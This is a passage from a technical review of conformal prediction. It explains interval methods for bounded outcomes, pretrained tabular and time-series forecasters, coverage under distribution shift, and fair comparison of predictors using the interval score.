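A predictor can also be accurate on average and give badly shaped intervals. For example, the share of a loan that a bank loses when the borrower defaults lies between 0 and 1. If the predicted share is 0.05 and the half-width is 0.2, the interval runs from −0.15 to 0.25. Cutting it off at zero doesn't reduce coverage, but the constant width still doesn't account for outcomes varying less near the limits. The standard deviation can be as high as 0.5 for an outcome with mean 0.5, but no higher than 0.14 for one with mean 0.02.

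*Conformalized Regression for Continuous Bounded Outcomes* (Wu, Leisen and Rubio, 2026) builds these limits into the predictor. One option is to fit a linear model to log(y/(1 − y)), which can take any value, and convert the interval back. An interval of 0 ± 1 on this scale becomes 0.27 to 0.73, and −3 ± 1 becomes 0.02 to 0.12. Another option is beta regression, which assumes that the outcome follows a beta distribution, a flexible family of distributions between 0 and 1.

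Their preferred score uses the whole predicted distribution. It converts the outcome's percentile in that distribution to the corresponding standard normal value and takes the absolute value, so the 5th and 95th percentiles both score 1.645. If the predicted distributions are correct, the calibrated threshold for 90% intervals is close to 1.645, and the interval runs from the model's 5% to its 95% quantile. If the predicted distributions are too narrow, the threshold rises. At a threshold of 2, the interval runs from the 2.3% to the 97.7% quantile. The interval always stays between 0 and 1 and can be longer on one side of the prediction than on the other.

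In simulations, Wu and colleagues found that coverage held even when the model was wrong. But as with scaled residuals, calibration corrects only the overall width of the intervals, not how the width varies between cases.

### Pretrained networks for tables

Recent pretrained tabular networks, such as TabPFN and TabICL, learn from a large collection of data sets, many of them synthetic, how outcomes in a table tend to depend on covariates. The analyst supplies the training cases as input, and the network returns a predicted distribution for each new case without further fitting. Split conformal prediction works with these networks as with any other predictor, provided that the network treats calibration and test cases alike when it processes them together.

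*TabReliBench* (Zhao, Guo and colleagues, 2026) compared pretrained networks with older methods on 81 regression data sets, using up to 5,000 training cases from each. All nine pretrained networks ranked higher in accuracy than boosted trees, an ordinary neural network and BART (a Bayesian sum of trees). Seven of the nine also predicted distributions. Their 90% intervals covered close to 90% of outcomes before any calibration and were much narrower than BART's.

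Zhao and colleagues then calibrated these seven networks and BART with the score from conformalised quantile regression. BART's intervals had covered too many outcomes, so calibration shortened them considerably, but the intervals from all seven networks were still narrower. Calibration had made marginal coverage nearly equal, so the remaining difference in width came from the predictors. BART was the only older method in this part of the study, so the results do not show how calibrated intervals from boosted trees would compare.

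Accuracy was a poor guide to coverage before calibration. Across data sets, errors in coverage were most closely related to the number of training cases and the number of training cases per covariate, while accuracy depended more on how strongly the covariates were related to the outcome. Coverage also remained uneven across the covariate space after calibration. In the regions where coverage was worst, it often fell further, most of all for BART, whose overly wide intervals had kept coverage higher there before calibration. None of the nine calibration methods that Zhao and colleagues tried consistently closed these gaps in coverage.

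Park, Park and Chang (2026), in *Conformal Prediction and Conditional Coverage for Tabular Foundation Models*, asked how to divide a fixed number of cases between training and calibration. With 1,536 cases, giving the network 512 and calibrating on the other 1,024 brought average coverage closer to the 95% target than giving it all of them without calibration. When they varied the split, a larger calibration set made the predictions less accurate but reduced the error in marginal coverage in every combination of data and network they tried.

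This differs from Le Bars and Humbert's advice to favour training because they want short intervals, while Park and colleagues want the coverage from a single calibration set to be close to its target. With continuous scores and a nominal level of 95%, realised coverage has a standard deviation of about 2 percentage points with 100 calibration cases and 0.7 points with 1,000. Pretrained networks also gain little from more training cases after a certain number, so holding cases back for calibration hurts their accuracy less.

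A full predicted distribution also allows prediction sets made up of several separate intervals. Park and colleagues score an outcome by the total predicted probability of all values whose density is at least as high, so the set contains the most likely values even if they lie in separate regions. Suppose an outcome is equally likely to come from a normal distribution around −3 or one around 3, each with standard deviation 0.5. The 95% set then consists of two pieces with a total length of 3.9, whereas an interval with equal tails must include the gap between them and is 7.6 long. In simulations with two such peaks, Park and colleagues' sets were 15% to 56% shorter than intervals from conformalised quantile regression based on the same network outputs. The super oracle's interval would also be too long for such data, because it is optimal only when the noise has a single central peak.

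## When new cases differ from the calibration data

The random forest that underestimated older people's ages still gave intervals with the right coverage, because the calibration photographs also included people over 50. If they had shown only younger people, the intervals would have been less than half as wide and would have missed most of the older ages. Coverage is independent of the predictor only if the calibration cases and the new case are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally probable. Otherwise, coverage depends on how the predictor's errors on new cases compare with its errors on the calibration cases, which varies between classes of predictor.

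### Beyond the range of the data

Suppose that y equals x plus standard normal noise, and that all training and calibration cases have x between 0 and 10. With plenty of data, a straight line and a random forest both predict well in this range, and split conformal prediction gives both of them 90% intervals with a half-width close to 1.645. For a new case with x = 12, the line predicts 12, and its interval has about a 90% chance of containing the outcome. The forest groups the new case with the training cases that have the largest x, and predicts about 10. Its interval ends at about 11.645, so it contains the outcome only if the noise is below −0.355, which has a probability of 36%. At x = 14, the forest's coverage is below 1%.

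A random forest averages training outcomes, so its predictions can never lie outside their range. *Regression-Enhanced Random Forests* (2019) points out that a forest trained on past corn yields cannot forecast a record harvest, even if yields have risen for decades. *Forecasting with Hyper-Trees* (2024) describes the same limitation for tree-based forecasters in general. *Progression* (2024) ran simulations with test covariates far outside the training range, and an ordinary forest predicted worse than all three alternatives in every scenario. A kernel machine with a Gaussian kernel can do even worse, because its predictions return to 0 away from the data.

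The line does well at x = 12 only because the true relationship stays straight. If y levelled off at 10, the forest's intervals would cover 90% of outcomes there and the line's would cover 36%. We can't tell which predictor to trust from errors within the old range. *Extrapolation-Aware Nonparametric Statistical Inference* (2024) gives an example in which least squares fits a linear and a nonlinear relationship about equally well, with typical errors of 0.31 and 0.30, but gives misleading predictions outside the data when the relationship is nonlinear.

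Coverage can also fall when the new covariates stay within the old range. If all new cases have x above 0.9, the coverage of the intervals around the straight line fitted to y = x² drops from 90% to zero. In general, coverage after such a shift is the conditional coverage averaged over the new covariates, so a predictor whose intervals have equal coverage at all covariate values keeps the same coverage.

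### Weighting the calibration cases

Covariate shift is a change in the distribution of the covariates while the distribution of the outcome at given covariates stays the same. Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, restore coverage by giving more weight to the calibration cases that resemble the new ones. The weights come from the density ratio w(x), which is how common the covariates x are among new cases divided by how common they are among old ones. Calibration case i gets the weight

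w(Xᵢ) / (w(X₁) + … + w(Xₙ) + w(x)),

where x belongs to the new case. The half-width is the smallest q for which the calibration cases with scores up to q have a total weight of at least 1 − α. The remaining weight, w(x) divided by the same sum, belongs to the new case, whose unknown score counts as infinite.

This is the ranking argument with unequal probabilities. If we know the n + 1 cases but not which one is new, the probability that a given case is the new one is proportional to its density ratio. If all the ratios are equal, the half-width is the same as before.

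Suppose an agent's calibration set has 80 flats and 20 farmhouses, in line with past sales, but half of the new properties are farmhouses. The ratio is 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 for flats and 0.5/0.2 = 2.5 for farmhouses, so each farmhouse counts as much as four flats. These unequal weights reduce the effective sample size used to set the half-width. A common formula for it, the square of the sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares, gives 64 instead of 100.

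Tibshirani and colleagues tested the method on 1,503 noise measurements from aircraft wing sections, with a linear model as the predictor. They simulated a shift by drawing test cases with unequal probabilities, and repeated the experiment 5,000 times with a target coverage of 90%. Ordinary split conformal intervals covered 90.2% of outcomes without the shift and 82.2% with it. Weighting with the true ratio raised coverage under the shift to 90.8%.

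The true ratio is rarely known, but an analyst who has the covariates of many new cases can estimate it by training a classifier to tell new cases from old ones. Each case's weight is p/(1 − p), where p is the estimated probability that the case is new. This weight estimates the ratio up to a constant factor, which cancels out. Logistic regression and random forests both gave average coverage of 91.0%. The forest sometimes gave p = 1, which makes the weight infinite, so Tibshirani and colleagues limited p to between 0.01 and 0.99. Even then, the forest's weights sometimes produced much longer intervals. Logistic regression had an advantage because the simulated shift had exactly the form it assumes.

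With the right weights, marginal coverage no longer depends on the predictor, but width still does. The weighted intervals were longer than ordinary ones with the same effective sample size, because the linear model had been fitted to the old mix of cases. When a few weights are large, coverage from one calibration set can also be further from its target. *Sharp training-conditional coverage for conformal prediction under covariate shift* (2026) points out that bounds based on the largest ratio can exaggerate this problem. If the ratio is about 21 in one tiny region and 0.99 elsewhere, such bounds divide the size of the calibration set by 21, although its effective size falls by only about a sixth.

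Weighting cannot fix the forest's interval at x = 12, because no old case has x above 10. The density ratio there is infinite, so the method cannot produce a finite interval.

### A bound on lost coverage

Many changes are not covariate shifts, and the analyst may not know what form they take. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability*, bound the loss of coverage for any kind of data. The analyst fixes a weight wᵢ between 0 and 1 for each old case in advance, usually larger for recent cases, and gives the new case a weight of 1. Dividing each weight by their sum gives w̃ᵢ. Coverage is then at least

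1 − α − Σ w̃ᵢ d(R(Z), R(Zⁱ)).

Here Z is the list of all n + 1 cases, Zⁱ is the same list with the new case and old case i swapped, and R gives the residuals. The total variation distance d is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event. It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that do not overlap. If the data are exchangeable, every distance is zero whatever the weights, so weighting the cases unnecessarily does not weaken the guarantee.

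The bound depends on the predictor because it compares residuals. In the example with x = 12, the new case is nothing like the old ones, and the distance between the raw data before and after a swap is 1. But with the true line as the predictor, the residuals are just noise, which has the same distribution at every x, so the distances between residuals before and after a swap are zero and no coverage is lost. With the forest, the new residual is centred on 2 instead of 0, and these distances are large. A predictor is similarly unaffected by drift in covariates that it ignores.

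For independent cases, each distance is at most twice the distance between the distributions of case i and the new case. Suppose the distribution drifts by at most ε per time step and the weights shrink by a factor ρ for each step into the past. The coverage loss is then at most 2ε/(1 − ρ), or 2 percentage points for ε = 0.0001 and ρ = 0.99. After an abrupt change k steps ago, the loss is at most ρᵏ, which for ρ = 0.99 is 37 points after 100 steps and 5 points after 300. A smaller ρ reduces the weight of old cases faster but leaves less data for calibration. If ρ is 0.9 or less, 90% intervals are always infinite.

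Barber and colleagues compared three versions of full conformal prediction at the 90% level. They simulated 2,000 cases from a linear model with noise variance 1 and coefficients that either changed abruptly twice or drifted steadily. They also predicted electricity transfers between two Australian states at 3,444 points in time. The weights used ρ = 0.99, and in the last version least squares also gave recent cases more weight. The table gives average widths, with coverage in brackets.

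| Scores and predictor | No change | Abrupt changes | Drift | Electricity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights, least squares | 3.31 (90.0%) | 5.99 (83.5%) | 3.73 (83.8%) | 0.565 (85.2%) |
| Weighted scores, least squares | 3.39 (90.7%) | 6.83 (88.4%) | 4.29 (88.8%) | 0.606 (89.0%) |
| Weighted scores, weighted least squares | 3.42 (90.7%) | 4.13 (90.6%) | 3.45 (90.7%) | 0.527 (89.3%) |

Weighting the scores recovers most of the lost coverage by widening the intervals. Weighting the fit as well makes them narrower than the unweighted intervals, because the predictor follows the change. When Barber and colleagues shuffled the electricity records, the unweighted method covered 89.9%, which confirms that the order of the data had caused the loss.

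Full conformal prediction normally requires a fitting method that treats all cases alike, which weighted least squares does not do. The remedy is to swap the places of the new case and a randomly chosen case in the fit.

### Adjusting the level after each forecast

In forecasting, the analyst soon learns whether each interval contained the outcome. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, use this feedback to correct the level. At time t the analyst builds an interval at level 1 − αₜ, and then sets

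αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + γ(α − errₜ),

where errₜ is 1 after a miss and 0 after a hit. With α = 0.1 and their step size γ of 0.005, a miss lowers αₜ by 0.0045 and widens the next interval, while a hit raises αₜ by 0.0005. Nine hits therefore cancel one miss. A larger γ reacts faster but makes the widths less stable.

The share of misses over T forecasts differs from α by at most

(max(α₁, 1 − α₁) + γ)/(γT).

Starting from α₁ = 0.1, this bound is 18 percentage points after 1,000 forecasts and 1.8 points after 10,000. The proof needs no assumption about the data or the predictor. If αₜ falls below 0, the interval is infinite and cannot miss, so αₜ rises again. If αₜ exceeds 1, the interval is empty and must miss, so αₜ falls. αₜ therefore stays between −γ and 1 + γ, which is possible only if its rises after hits and its falls after misses nearly cancel.

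The guarantee covers only the long-run average, so it can hold even when a poor predictor makes the intervals useless. Suppose a series rises steadily, and a forest fitted once to old data keeps predicting the old maximum. If the calibration scores are also old, eventually every finite interval misses. After at most a couple of hundred such misses, αₜ falls below 0. From then on, the method gives about nine infinite intervals for every finite one that misses, and its long-run coverage is exactly 90%.

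Infinite intervals also occur with real data. In *Online Conformal Prediction via Universal Portfolio Algorithms* (2026), a later version of the method, DtACI, covered 93.9% of outcomes in an electricity demand series. Its median interval width was similar to other methods', but its average width was infinite.

Gibbs and Candès tested their method on stock volatility, using a standard volatility model refitted to the last 1,250 trading days. With a fixed level, coverage over two-year periods deviated far from 90%, such as for the mortgage company Fannie Mae during the 2008 financial crisis, but with the adaptive level it stayed close to 90%. They show results for four of twelve stocks, chosen because the fixed level clearly failed on them, but they report that the adaptive method did well on all twelve. In simulations in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Time Series Forecasting* (2025),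 an abrupt shift reduced the coverage of nominal 90% split conformal intervals to about 84%, while the coverage of adaptive intervals stayed near 90%. Both covered about 90% in series whose behaviour did not change over time, even though successive values depended on each other.

Updating the predictor reduces how much the level has to be adjusted. In *Optimal training-conditional regret for online conformal prediction* (2026), three approaches were compared on drifting data, and a linear predictor updated after each observation gave the narrowest intervals, with stable coverage. The old residuals may need updating too, because they are the errors of an outdated predictor. *Online conformal inference with retrospective adjustment for faster adaptation to distribution shift* (2025) found that kernel ridge regression with revised past residuals outperformed more elaborate adaptive learners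 that only added new residuals to the old ones.

### Comparisons of forecasters

*Foundation models for time series forecasting* (Achour, Bouher and colleagues, 2025) applied the same split conformal method to several forecasters. Some were pretrained networks, which forecast a new series without being fitted to it, so nearly all of the series' history can be used for calibration. The table shows results for hourly data from ERCOT, the Texas electricity grid operator, with forecasts up to a week ahead and a nominal level of 90%. Errors and widths are relative to those of a forecast that repeats the last value, and coverage is in brackets.

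| Forecaster | Error, 1 year of data | Width, 1 year of data | Error, 93 days of data | Width, 93 days of data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last value | 1.00 | 1.00 (91.8%) | 1.00 | 1.00 (86.7%) |
| Same hour last week | 1.56 | 0.65 (72.0%) | 0.93 | 1.06 (100%) |
| LightGBM, 20% for training | 0.85 | 1.03 (96.7%) | 1.49 | 0.79 (86.0%) |
| LightGBM, 80% for training | 0.77 | 0.56 (90.2%) | 0.92 | 0.56 (88.5%) |
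| Chronos-Bolt (pretrained) | 0.63 | 0.42 (86.3%) | 0.53 | 0.45 (90.4%) |
| TimesFM (pretrained) | 0.60 | 0.45 (86.8%) | 0.52 | 0.49 (93.1%) |

With exchangeable data, coverage would be close to 90% in every row. With a year of data, it ranged from 72.0% to 96.7%, and Achour and colleagues attribute the shortfalls to the lack of exchangeability. LightGBM with 20% of the data for training probably had high coverage because of seasonal differences. It was trained on the first ten weeks of the year and calibrated on the other seasons, where its errors were larger, but the test week fell in the season it was trained on.

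The pretrained networks were the most accurate and had the narrowest intervals. With a year of data, their intervals were narrower partly because they covered the true value less often than intended. With 93 days of data, Chronos-Bolt reached 90.4% coverage with intervals about a fifth narrower than those of the better LightGBM version. The coverage figures are imprecise because each comes from only 20 test weeks and errors within a week tend to be correlated.

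The calibration method can matter as much as the forecaster. Jin, Lee and Kim (2026), in *Retrieval-Corrected Conformal Prediction for Time Series*, combined two neural networks, an LSTM and a Transformer, with seven conformal methods. On electricity data, split conformal intervals covered about 95% with either network but were 0.21 wide for the LSTM and 0.30 for the Transformer. Their own method builds an interval from the residuals of the 64 most similar past situations and rescales it on calibration data, so the width can follow changes in the size of the errors. On solar data with the LSTM, this method reduced the average width from 35.2 to 18.3 and coverage from 91.5% to 90.4%.

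Even a crude forecaster can come close to the coverage of adaptive methods. *Report the Floor* (Manokhin, 2026) used the last value as the forecast for 2,217 series and a conformal quantile of past changes as the half-width. For one-step forecasts at a nominal level of 95%, its intervals covered 91% of outcomes on average, compared with 90% for adaptive conformal inference. But they were typically 13% to 36% wider than those of the leading adaptive methods. At longer horizons, coverage fell because the last value became outdated while the half-width still reflected one-step changes.

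Calibrating each forecast distance separately avoids this mismatch. *pyconformal* (2026) did this on three real series, adding each new error to the calibration set once it was known, and reached the nominal 90% coverage without weights or an adaptive level. *Conformal Prediction Algorithms for Time Series Forecasting* (Sabashvili, 2026) also found that a multi-step split method reached 90% coverage on monthly sales data. This method was the most efficient of those compared, all of which used the same forecaster.

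## What a fair comparison of predictors requires

In the comparison of electricity forecasters, coverage ranged from 72% to 97%, so interval widths alone could not show which forecaster was best. Even with exchangeable data, an analyst has to decide whether to look for the predictor with narrower intervals on average or the one that better serves each kind of case, such as flats and farmhouses. When two predictors give different intervals for a single case, conformal prediction cannot be used to determine which one to believe.

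### Two valid intervals for the same case

Let Y = X₁ + X₂, where X₁ and X₂ are independent standard normal variables. One predictor uses X₁ as its prediction of Y, and the other uses X₂. Each predictor's error is the variable it leaves out, so with a large calibration set both have 90% intervals with a half-width of 1.645.

For a new case with X₁ = 2 and X₂ = −2, the first interval runs from 0.355 to 3.645 and the second from −3.645 to −0.355. They do not overlap, and neither contains the outcome, which is 0. The two intervals do not overlap in 2% of cases, and in a quarter of those neither contains the outcome.

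Two intervals that do not overlap cannot each have a 90% chance of containing this outcome, because the chances would add up to 180%. The 90% is the share of cases in a population in which the interval contains the outcome, and it depends on the population. The first interval contains the outcome in 90% of all cases and in 90% of cases with X₁ = 2, but in none of the cases with X₂ = −2, and the new case belongs to all three populations.

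Validity describes how often a procedure's intervals contain the true value over many cases. A doctor can therefore have two such intervals for one patient even though both procedures are valid. Bian and Barber (2023), in *Training-conditional coverage for distribution-free predictive inference*, distinguish this average from the probability that the interval is correct for a patient with given covariates, which no useful method can guarantee without assumptions.

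The reply is correct, but the doctor still has to treat the patient. The conflict is useful because it shows that each predictor lacks information the other has. *On the Comparison of Interval Forecasts* (Askanazi, Diebold and colleagues, 2018) points out that two forecasts can each be optimal for a different set of information. A predictor fitted to both covariates would learn to add them and predict every outcome exactly. Taking the overlap of two 95% intervals also keeps 90% coverage, but here the intervals, 0.04 to 3.96 and −3.96 to −0.04, do not overlap.

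### Comparing kinds of cases

The same example shows how comparing coverage by group can mislead. If an analyst groups the test cases by X₁, the first predictor covers 90% of every group, while the second covers every case with X₁ between −1.645 and 1.645 and no others. Grouping by X₂ reverses the result. A predictor's coverage tends to look even across groups based on the covariates it uses, so the analyst should choose the groups in advance and include some based on covariates that only one of the predictors uses.

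Average width can also hide differences that matter to some users. Suppose one predictor's intervals are $40,000 wide for flats and $160,000 wide for farmhouses, while another's are $70,000 wide for both. If 80% of the houses are flats, the first predictor has the narrower average, at $64,000. A farmhouse owner might still prefer the second, but only if its intervals cover 90% of farmhouses. Checking that coverage requires many farmhouses in the test set. With 20, random sampling alone gives the measured coverage a standard deviation of about 7 percentage points.

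### How much of a difference is luck

Average widths are easier to estimate, but they also depend on which cases happen to be in the calibration set. In split conformal prediction, the half-width q is the k-th smallest of the n calibration scores, and the realised coverage is the share of the score distribution below q. If the scores are continuous and the cases are independent draws from one distribution, the shares below the n calibration scores are independent and uniform between 0 and 1. The realised coverage is the k-th smallest of these shares, so it follows a beta distribution with parameters k and n + 1 − k, whatever the predictor.

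With 99 calibration cases at the 90% level, realised coverage follows a Beta(90, 10) distribution. Its mean is 90% and its standard deviation is 3 percentage points, using the variance formula α(1 − α)/(n + 2) from Angelopoulos and colleagues. About 6% of calibration sets give coverage below 85%, and about 3% give coverage above 95%. *Conformal Prediction via Transported Beta Laws* (2026) calls the unlucky sets "bad calibration" events.

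An interval may be narrower only because it covers less. If the errors are normal with standard deviation 1, the correct half-width for 90% coverage is 1.645, but an interval with 87% coverage has a half-width of 1.51 and one with 93% has 1.81. When two equally accurate predictors have separate calibration sets of 99 cases, the difference between their half-widths has a standard deviation of about 12% of the correct value. With 999 cases each, this falls to 4%.

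Measured coverage varies even more, because the test set is also finite. *Universal distribution of the empirical coverage in split conformal prediction* (2023) shows that it follows a beta-binomial distribution exactly. *Auditing Construct Overlap in Explainable Machine Learning* (2026), which predicts students' depression scores, calibrates its 90% intervals on 89 cases and tests them on another 89. The paper warns of "slight deviations from the nominal level", but under the beta-binomial distribution, measured coverage has a standard deviation of 4.5 percentage points. A larger test set could bring this no lower than 3.1 points, because all the test intervals share one half-width, set by the same 89 calibration cases.

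The simplest remedy is to give both predictors the same training, calibration and test cases. A calibration set with many unusual houses then raises both half-widths, so the difference between them changes less. This helps only to the extent that the predictors have large errors on the same cases. Sharing cases would not reduce the noise for the two predictors that use X₁ and X₂, because their errors are independent.

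Repeating the experiment with new random splits averages out much of the remaining random variation. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) recommends comparing the average coverage over many splits with its theoretical distribution, because a clear mismatch probably means the code has a mistake. However, splits of one data set overlap, so 50 of them contain much less information than 50 independent data sets. A standard error that treats the splits as independent is therefore usually too small.

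Analysts can also compare widths at matched coverage. After calibration, they adjust each predictor's q until its intervals cover exactly 90% of a large common test set, then compare the widths. This keeps chance differences in calibration from affecting the comparison. Because the adjustment uses the test outcomes, the test set can no longer serve as an independent check on coverage.

Matching coverage matters most in small samples. In a simulation with 50 cases, Wu and colleagues found 92.4% coverage for split conformal prediction and 90.4% for the full version, which had narrower intervals. Rounding explains the gap in coverage, which they attribute to the randomness of splitting. An even split leaves 25 calibration cases, so k is 0.9 × 26 = 23.4, rounded up to 24, and the expected coverage is 24/26, or 92.3%. For the full version it is 46/51, or 90.2%. With normal errors, a gap of this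 size would by itself make the split intervals about 7% wider. Calibration sets of 19, 99 or 999 cases avoid the rounding at the 90% level.

Split conformal prediction is useful for comparing predictors because its realised coverage varies equally for every predictor with continuous scores. Full conformal prediction and the jackknife+ do not guarantee this. For any distribution with continuous covariates, Bian and Barber construct a regression method for which, in large samples, about 10% of data sets give nominal 90% intervals that almost never contain the outcome. The method is artificial, but it shows that the spread of realised coverage can depend on the predictor. *Conformal prediction for full and sparse polynomial chaos expansions* (2026) measures this spread by finding the calibration set size at which the coverage of split conformal prediction would vary as much.

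### The interval score

Coverage and width are two numbers, and one predictor can be better on each. The interval score combines them. For an interval from l to u at nominal level 1 − α, it is

(u − l) + (2/α) × (distance from y to the interval),

where the distance is zero if the interval contains y. Lower scores are better. Unlike a nonconformity score, which helps to build an interval, the interval score judges the finished one. *A review of predictive uncertainty estimation with machine learning* (2022) traces it to work by Dunsmore in 1968, Winkler in 1972, and Gneiting and Raftery in 2007.

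At the 90% level, 2/α is 20. The interval from $254,000 to $314,000 scores 60,000 if the house sells for $300,000. If it sells for $320,000, the interval misses by $6,000 and scores 60,000 + 20 × 6,000 = 180,000. An interval from $244,000 to $324,000 scores 80,000 at either price. If these were the only two possible prices, the wider interval would have the better average score whenever the higher price had a probability above one in six.

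Because of the factor 2/α, forecasters get the lowest expected score by reporting the equal-tailed interval they believe in, which leaves out 5% of outcomes on each side. Raising the upper end by $1 always adds 1 to the width, and it reduces the penalty by 20 whenever the outcome lies above the interval. On average, these two effects balance when 5% of outcomes lie above the interval, and the same reasoning applies to the lower end. Up to a constant factor, the score is the sum of the pinball losses for the 5% and 95% quantiles.

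It is also much less sensitive than width to luck in calibration. The next table shows both for normal errors with standard deviation 1.

| Realised coverage | Width | Expected interval score |
|---|---|---|
| 87% | 3.03 | 4.16 |
| 90% | 3.29 | 4.13 |
| 93% | 3.62 | 4.18 |

An unlucky calibration set that lowers coverage by 3 points makes the interval 8% narrower but changes the score by only 1%. If another predictor's errors were 8% smaller throughout, its score would be 8% lower.

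Because the score gives one number per test case, an analyst can compare two predictors case by case. Suppose their scores average 4.0 and 4.2 over 400 test cases, both sets of scores have a standard deviation of 2, and the correlation between them is 0.9. The difference in averages is 1.4 standard errors if the analyst treats the scores as two separate samples, but 4.5 in a paired test, because most of the variation from case to case is common to both predictors.

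The Diebold-Mariano test, which allows for correlation between successive differences, is the usual paired test for forecasts over time. *Prediction intervals for economic fixed-event forecasts* (2022) reports coverage, length and interval score, and applies such tests to the score differences separately for each forecast horizon. A paired test on one split compares two particular fitted predictors, so the result might change with new training data. Demetrescu, Hanck and Hoga (2026), in *A robust test for equal predictive accuracy*, offer a rolling-window version that stays reliable despite estimation noise from model fitting.

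### Width alone and improvised criteria

The interval score can reverse a ranking by width even when both predictors have valid coverage. In the earlier example, predictor A has rare large errors and predictor B is always off by 2. Their 90% intervals have widths of 1 and 4, respectively. But A's intervals miss by 9.5 in 5% of cases, which adds 20 × 9.5 × 0.05 = 9.5 to their average score, making it 10.5, while B's is 4. Width is the better measure if all misses are equally bad for the user, and the interval score is better if distant misses are worse than near ones.

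The two measures also differ for skewed outcomes. If the outcome is exponential with mean 1, the shortest 90% interval runs from 0 to 2.30, and the equal-tailed interval runs from 0.05 to 3.00. The equal-tailed interval is 28% longer but has a lower expected interval score, 3.97 against 4.30. Comparing methods by interval score therefore disadvantages those that aim for the shortest interval.

Using another score would not solve this problem. In *Scoring Interval Forecasts*, Brehmer and Gneiting (2020) proved that for broad classes of distributions, no scoring function rewards forecasters for reporting their true shortest interval. For equal-tailed intervals, they show the interval score is essentially the only suitable choice that treats both sides alike and does not change when all values shift by a constant. Askanazi and colleagues call comparing intervals "difficult, and perhaps unsolvable"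 if forecasters declare only the nominal level and not the quantiles they aim for. They accept the common rule of preferring shorter intervals when both sets are correctly calibrated, but otherwise they would rather compare full predicted distributions.

A forecaster can manipulate average width even when coverage is correct. *Questioning the Coverage-Length Metric in Conformal Prediction* (Min, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes two doctors who know that 60% of patients recover within 4 years and 80% within 5. Alice tells every patient 0 to 4 years. Bob tells three quarters of patients, chosen at random, 0 to 5 years and the rest exactly 0. Both are right for 60% of patients, but Bob's intervals have an average length of 3.75 years, compared with Alice's 4. The interval score reveals the manipulation, because Bob's average score at the 60% level is worse than Alice's by at least 0.25, whatever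 the exact recovery times.

Min and colleagues warn that an analyst could use a milder version of Bob's method by accident, though nobody would use the method openly. If an analyst retrains a randomised model of the errors several times and reports the run with the shortest intervals, the shorter intervals are due to chance. Min and colleagues suggest also reporting how much the interval for the same case varies between runs.

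Some software combines coverage and width by a formula with a constant that the user chooses. The example in MAPIE's *Focus on intervals width* uses a criterion of the form

(1 − w) × exp(−η(c − 0.95)²),

where w is the average width divided by the range of the outcomes, c is the measured coverage and higher values are better. With η set to 0.001, nine methods get between 0.58 and 0.61, although their coverage runs from 95% to 98%. At this setting coverage hardly counts. Intervals of zero width that never contained an outcome would get 0.999 and beat all nine.

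Statisticians know this failure as Casella's paradox. A larger η would prevent it here, but the right value depends on the data, and two analysts who choose different values can rank the same methods differently. The interval score needs no such constant, because the nominal level sets the penalty for a miss. In the normal example, zero-width intervals at the prediction would score about 16, compared with 4.1 for correct intervals.

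### What to hold equal or declare

The setup of a comparison can matter as much as the predictors. Five things should be the same for every predictor or, where that is impossible, reported with the results.

- The data should include every case used for fitting, tuning or calibration. Out-of-bag calibration and an even split can use the same total in different ways, so the report should also state the division. Pretrained networks have also learned from other data sets, which might include the test data.
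- Tuning effort should be similar, for instance the same number of settings tried, and should not involve the test cases. Default settings favour random forests.
- The nonconformity score should be the same, or the comparison should show how much of the difference it causes.
- The outcome scale can change the ranking. For houses worth $100,000 and $500,000, intervals of ± $30,000 have an average width of $60,000, and intervals of ± 12% have one of $72,000. On a logarithmic scale the average widths are 0.37 and 0.24, so the percentage intervals are narrower.
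- The nominal level can do the same. In *Simple Macroeconomic Forecast Distributions for the G7 Economies* (2024), intervals for inflation based on forecasts by the International Monetary Fund had better interval scores than the benchmarks at the 50% level, but the benchmarks tended to do better at 80%.

### A comparison on ten data sets

Dewolf, De Baets and Waegeman (2021), in *Valid prediction intervals for regression problems*, compared eight methods on ten data sets of 135 to 52,397 cases. They used 50 random splits of each data set, tested on 20% of the cases and set the nominal level at 90%. For conformal calibration, they divided the other 80% evenly between fitting and calibration. They calibrated two of the methods, a neural network and a random forest, using plain residuals. The other six methods produce intervals of varying width themselves, and they tested these both uncalibrated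 and calibrated with the score from conformalised quantile regression.

Without calibration, coverage depended heavily on the method. Intervals based on the spread of a dropout ensemble, which switches off random parts of a network, covered between 31% and 96% of outcomes. With calibration, average coverage was between 89.0% and 91.3% for every method and data set, with one exception.

The exception is a Gaussian process that covered 85.9% after calibration on data about ship engines. With about 4,800 calibration and 2,400 test cases, coverage on a single split should have a standard deviation of about 0.75 points, so an average over 50 splits should not fall this far short by chance. An error in the computation is more likely, perhaps because the data contain almost no noise. Dewolf and colleagues don't mention the shortfall and conclude that all methods reached the desired coverage. Their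 other results fit the theory well. For the data on concrete, the theory predicts a standard deviation of 2.6 points, and the calibrated methods had between 2.2 and 2.8.

The table gives average interval widths after calibration for five of the methods, with outcomes rescaled to a variance of 1. The figures in brackets are R², the share of the outcome's variance that the predictor explains. A deep ensemble averages several networks that each predict a mean and a variance.

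| Predictor | Concrete strength | Power plant | Robot arm | Crime | School tests | Facebook comments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network, plain residual | 1.28 (0.83) | 0.75 (0.94) | 1.14 (0.88) | 2.02 (0.61) | 3.10 (0.12) | 0.44 (0.42) |
| Random forest, plain residual | 1.14 (0.87) | 0.66 (0.96) | 0.87 (0.93) | 2.01 (0.63) | 3.02 (0.16) | 0.38 (0.62) |
| Quantile regression network | 1.32 (0.82) | 0.73 (0.94) | 1.08 (0.89) | 1.70 (0.63) | 3.10 (0.12) | 0.29 (0.50) |
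| Deep ensemble | 1.32 (0.81) | 0.73 (0.95) | 1.62 (0.70) | 1.65 (0.64) | 3.03 (0.15) | extreme |
| Gaussian process | 1.23 (0.84) | 0.74 (0.95) | 3.05 (0.19) | 2.25 (0.46) | 3.01 (0.17) | too slow |

Dewolf and colleagues find no clear best method and attribute many of the differences between methods to violated assumptions. In the Facebook data, for example, comment counts are extremely skewed, and methods that assume normal errors did badly. The deep ensemble's intervals on these data were so wide that the researchers left them out. Calibration restored coverage but could not correct the interval widths.

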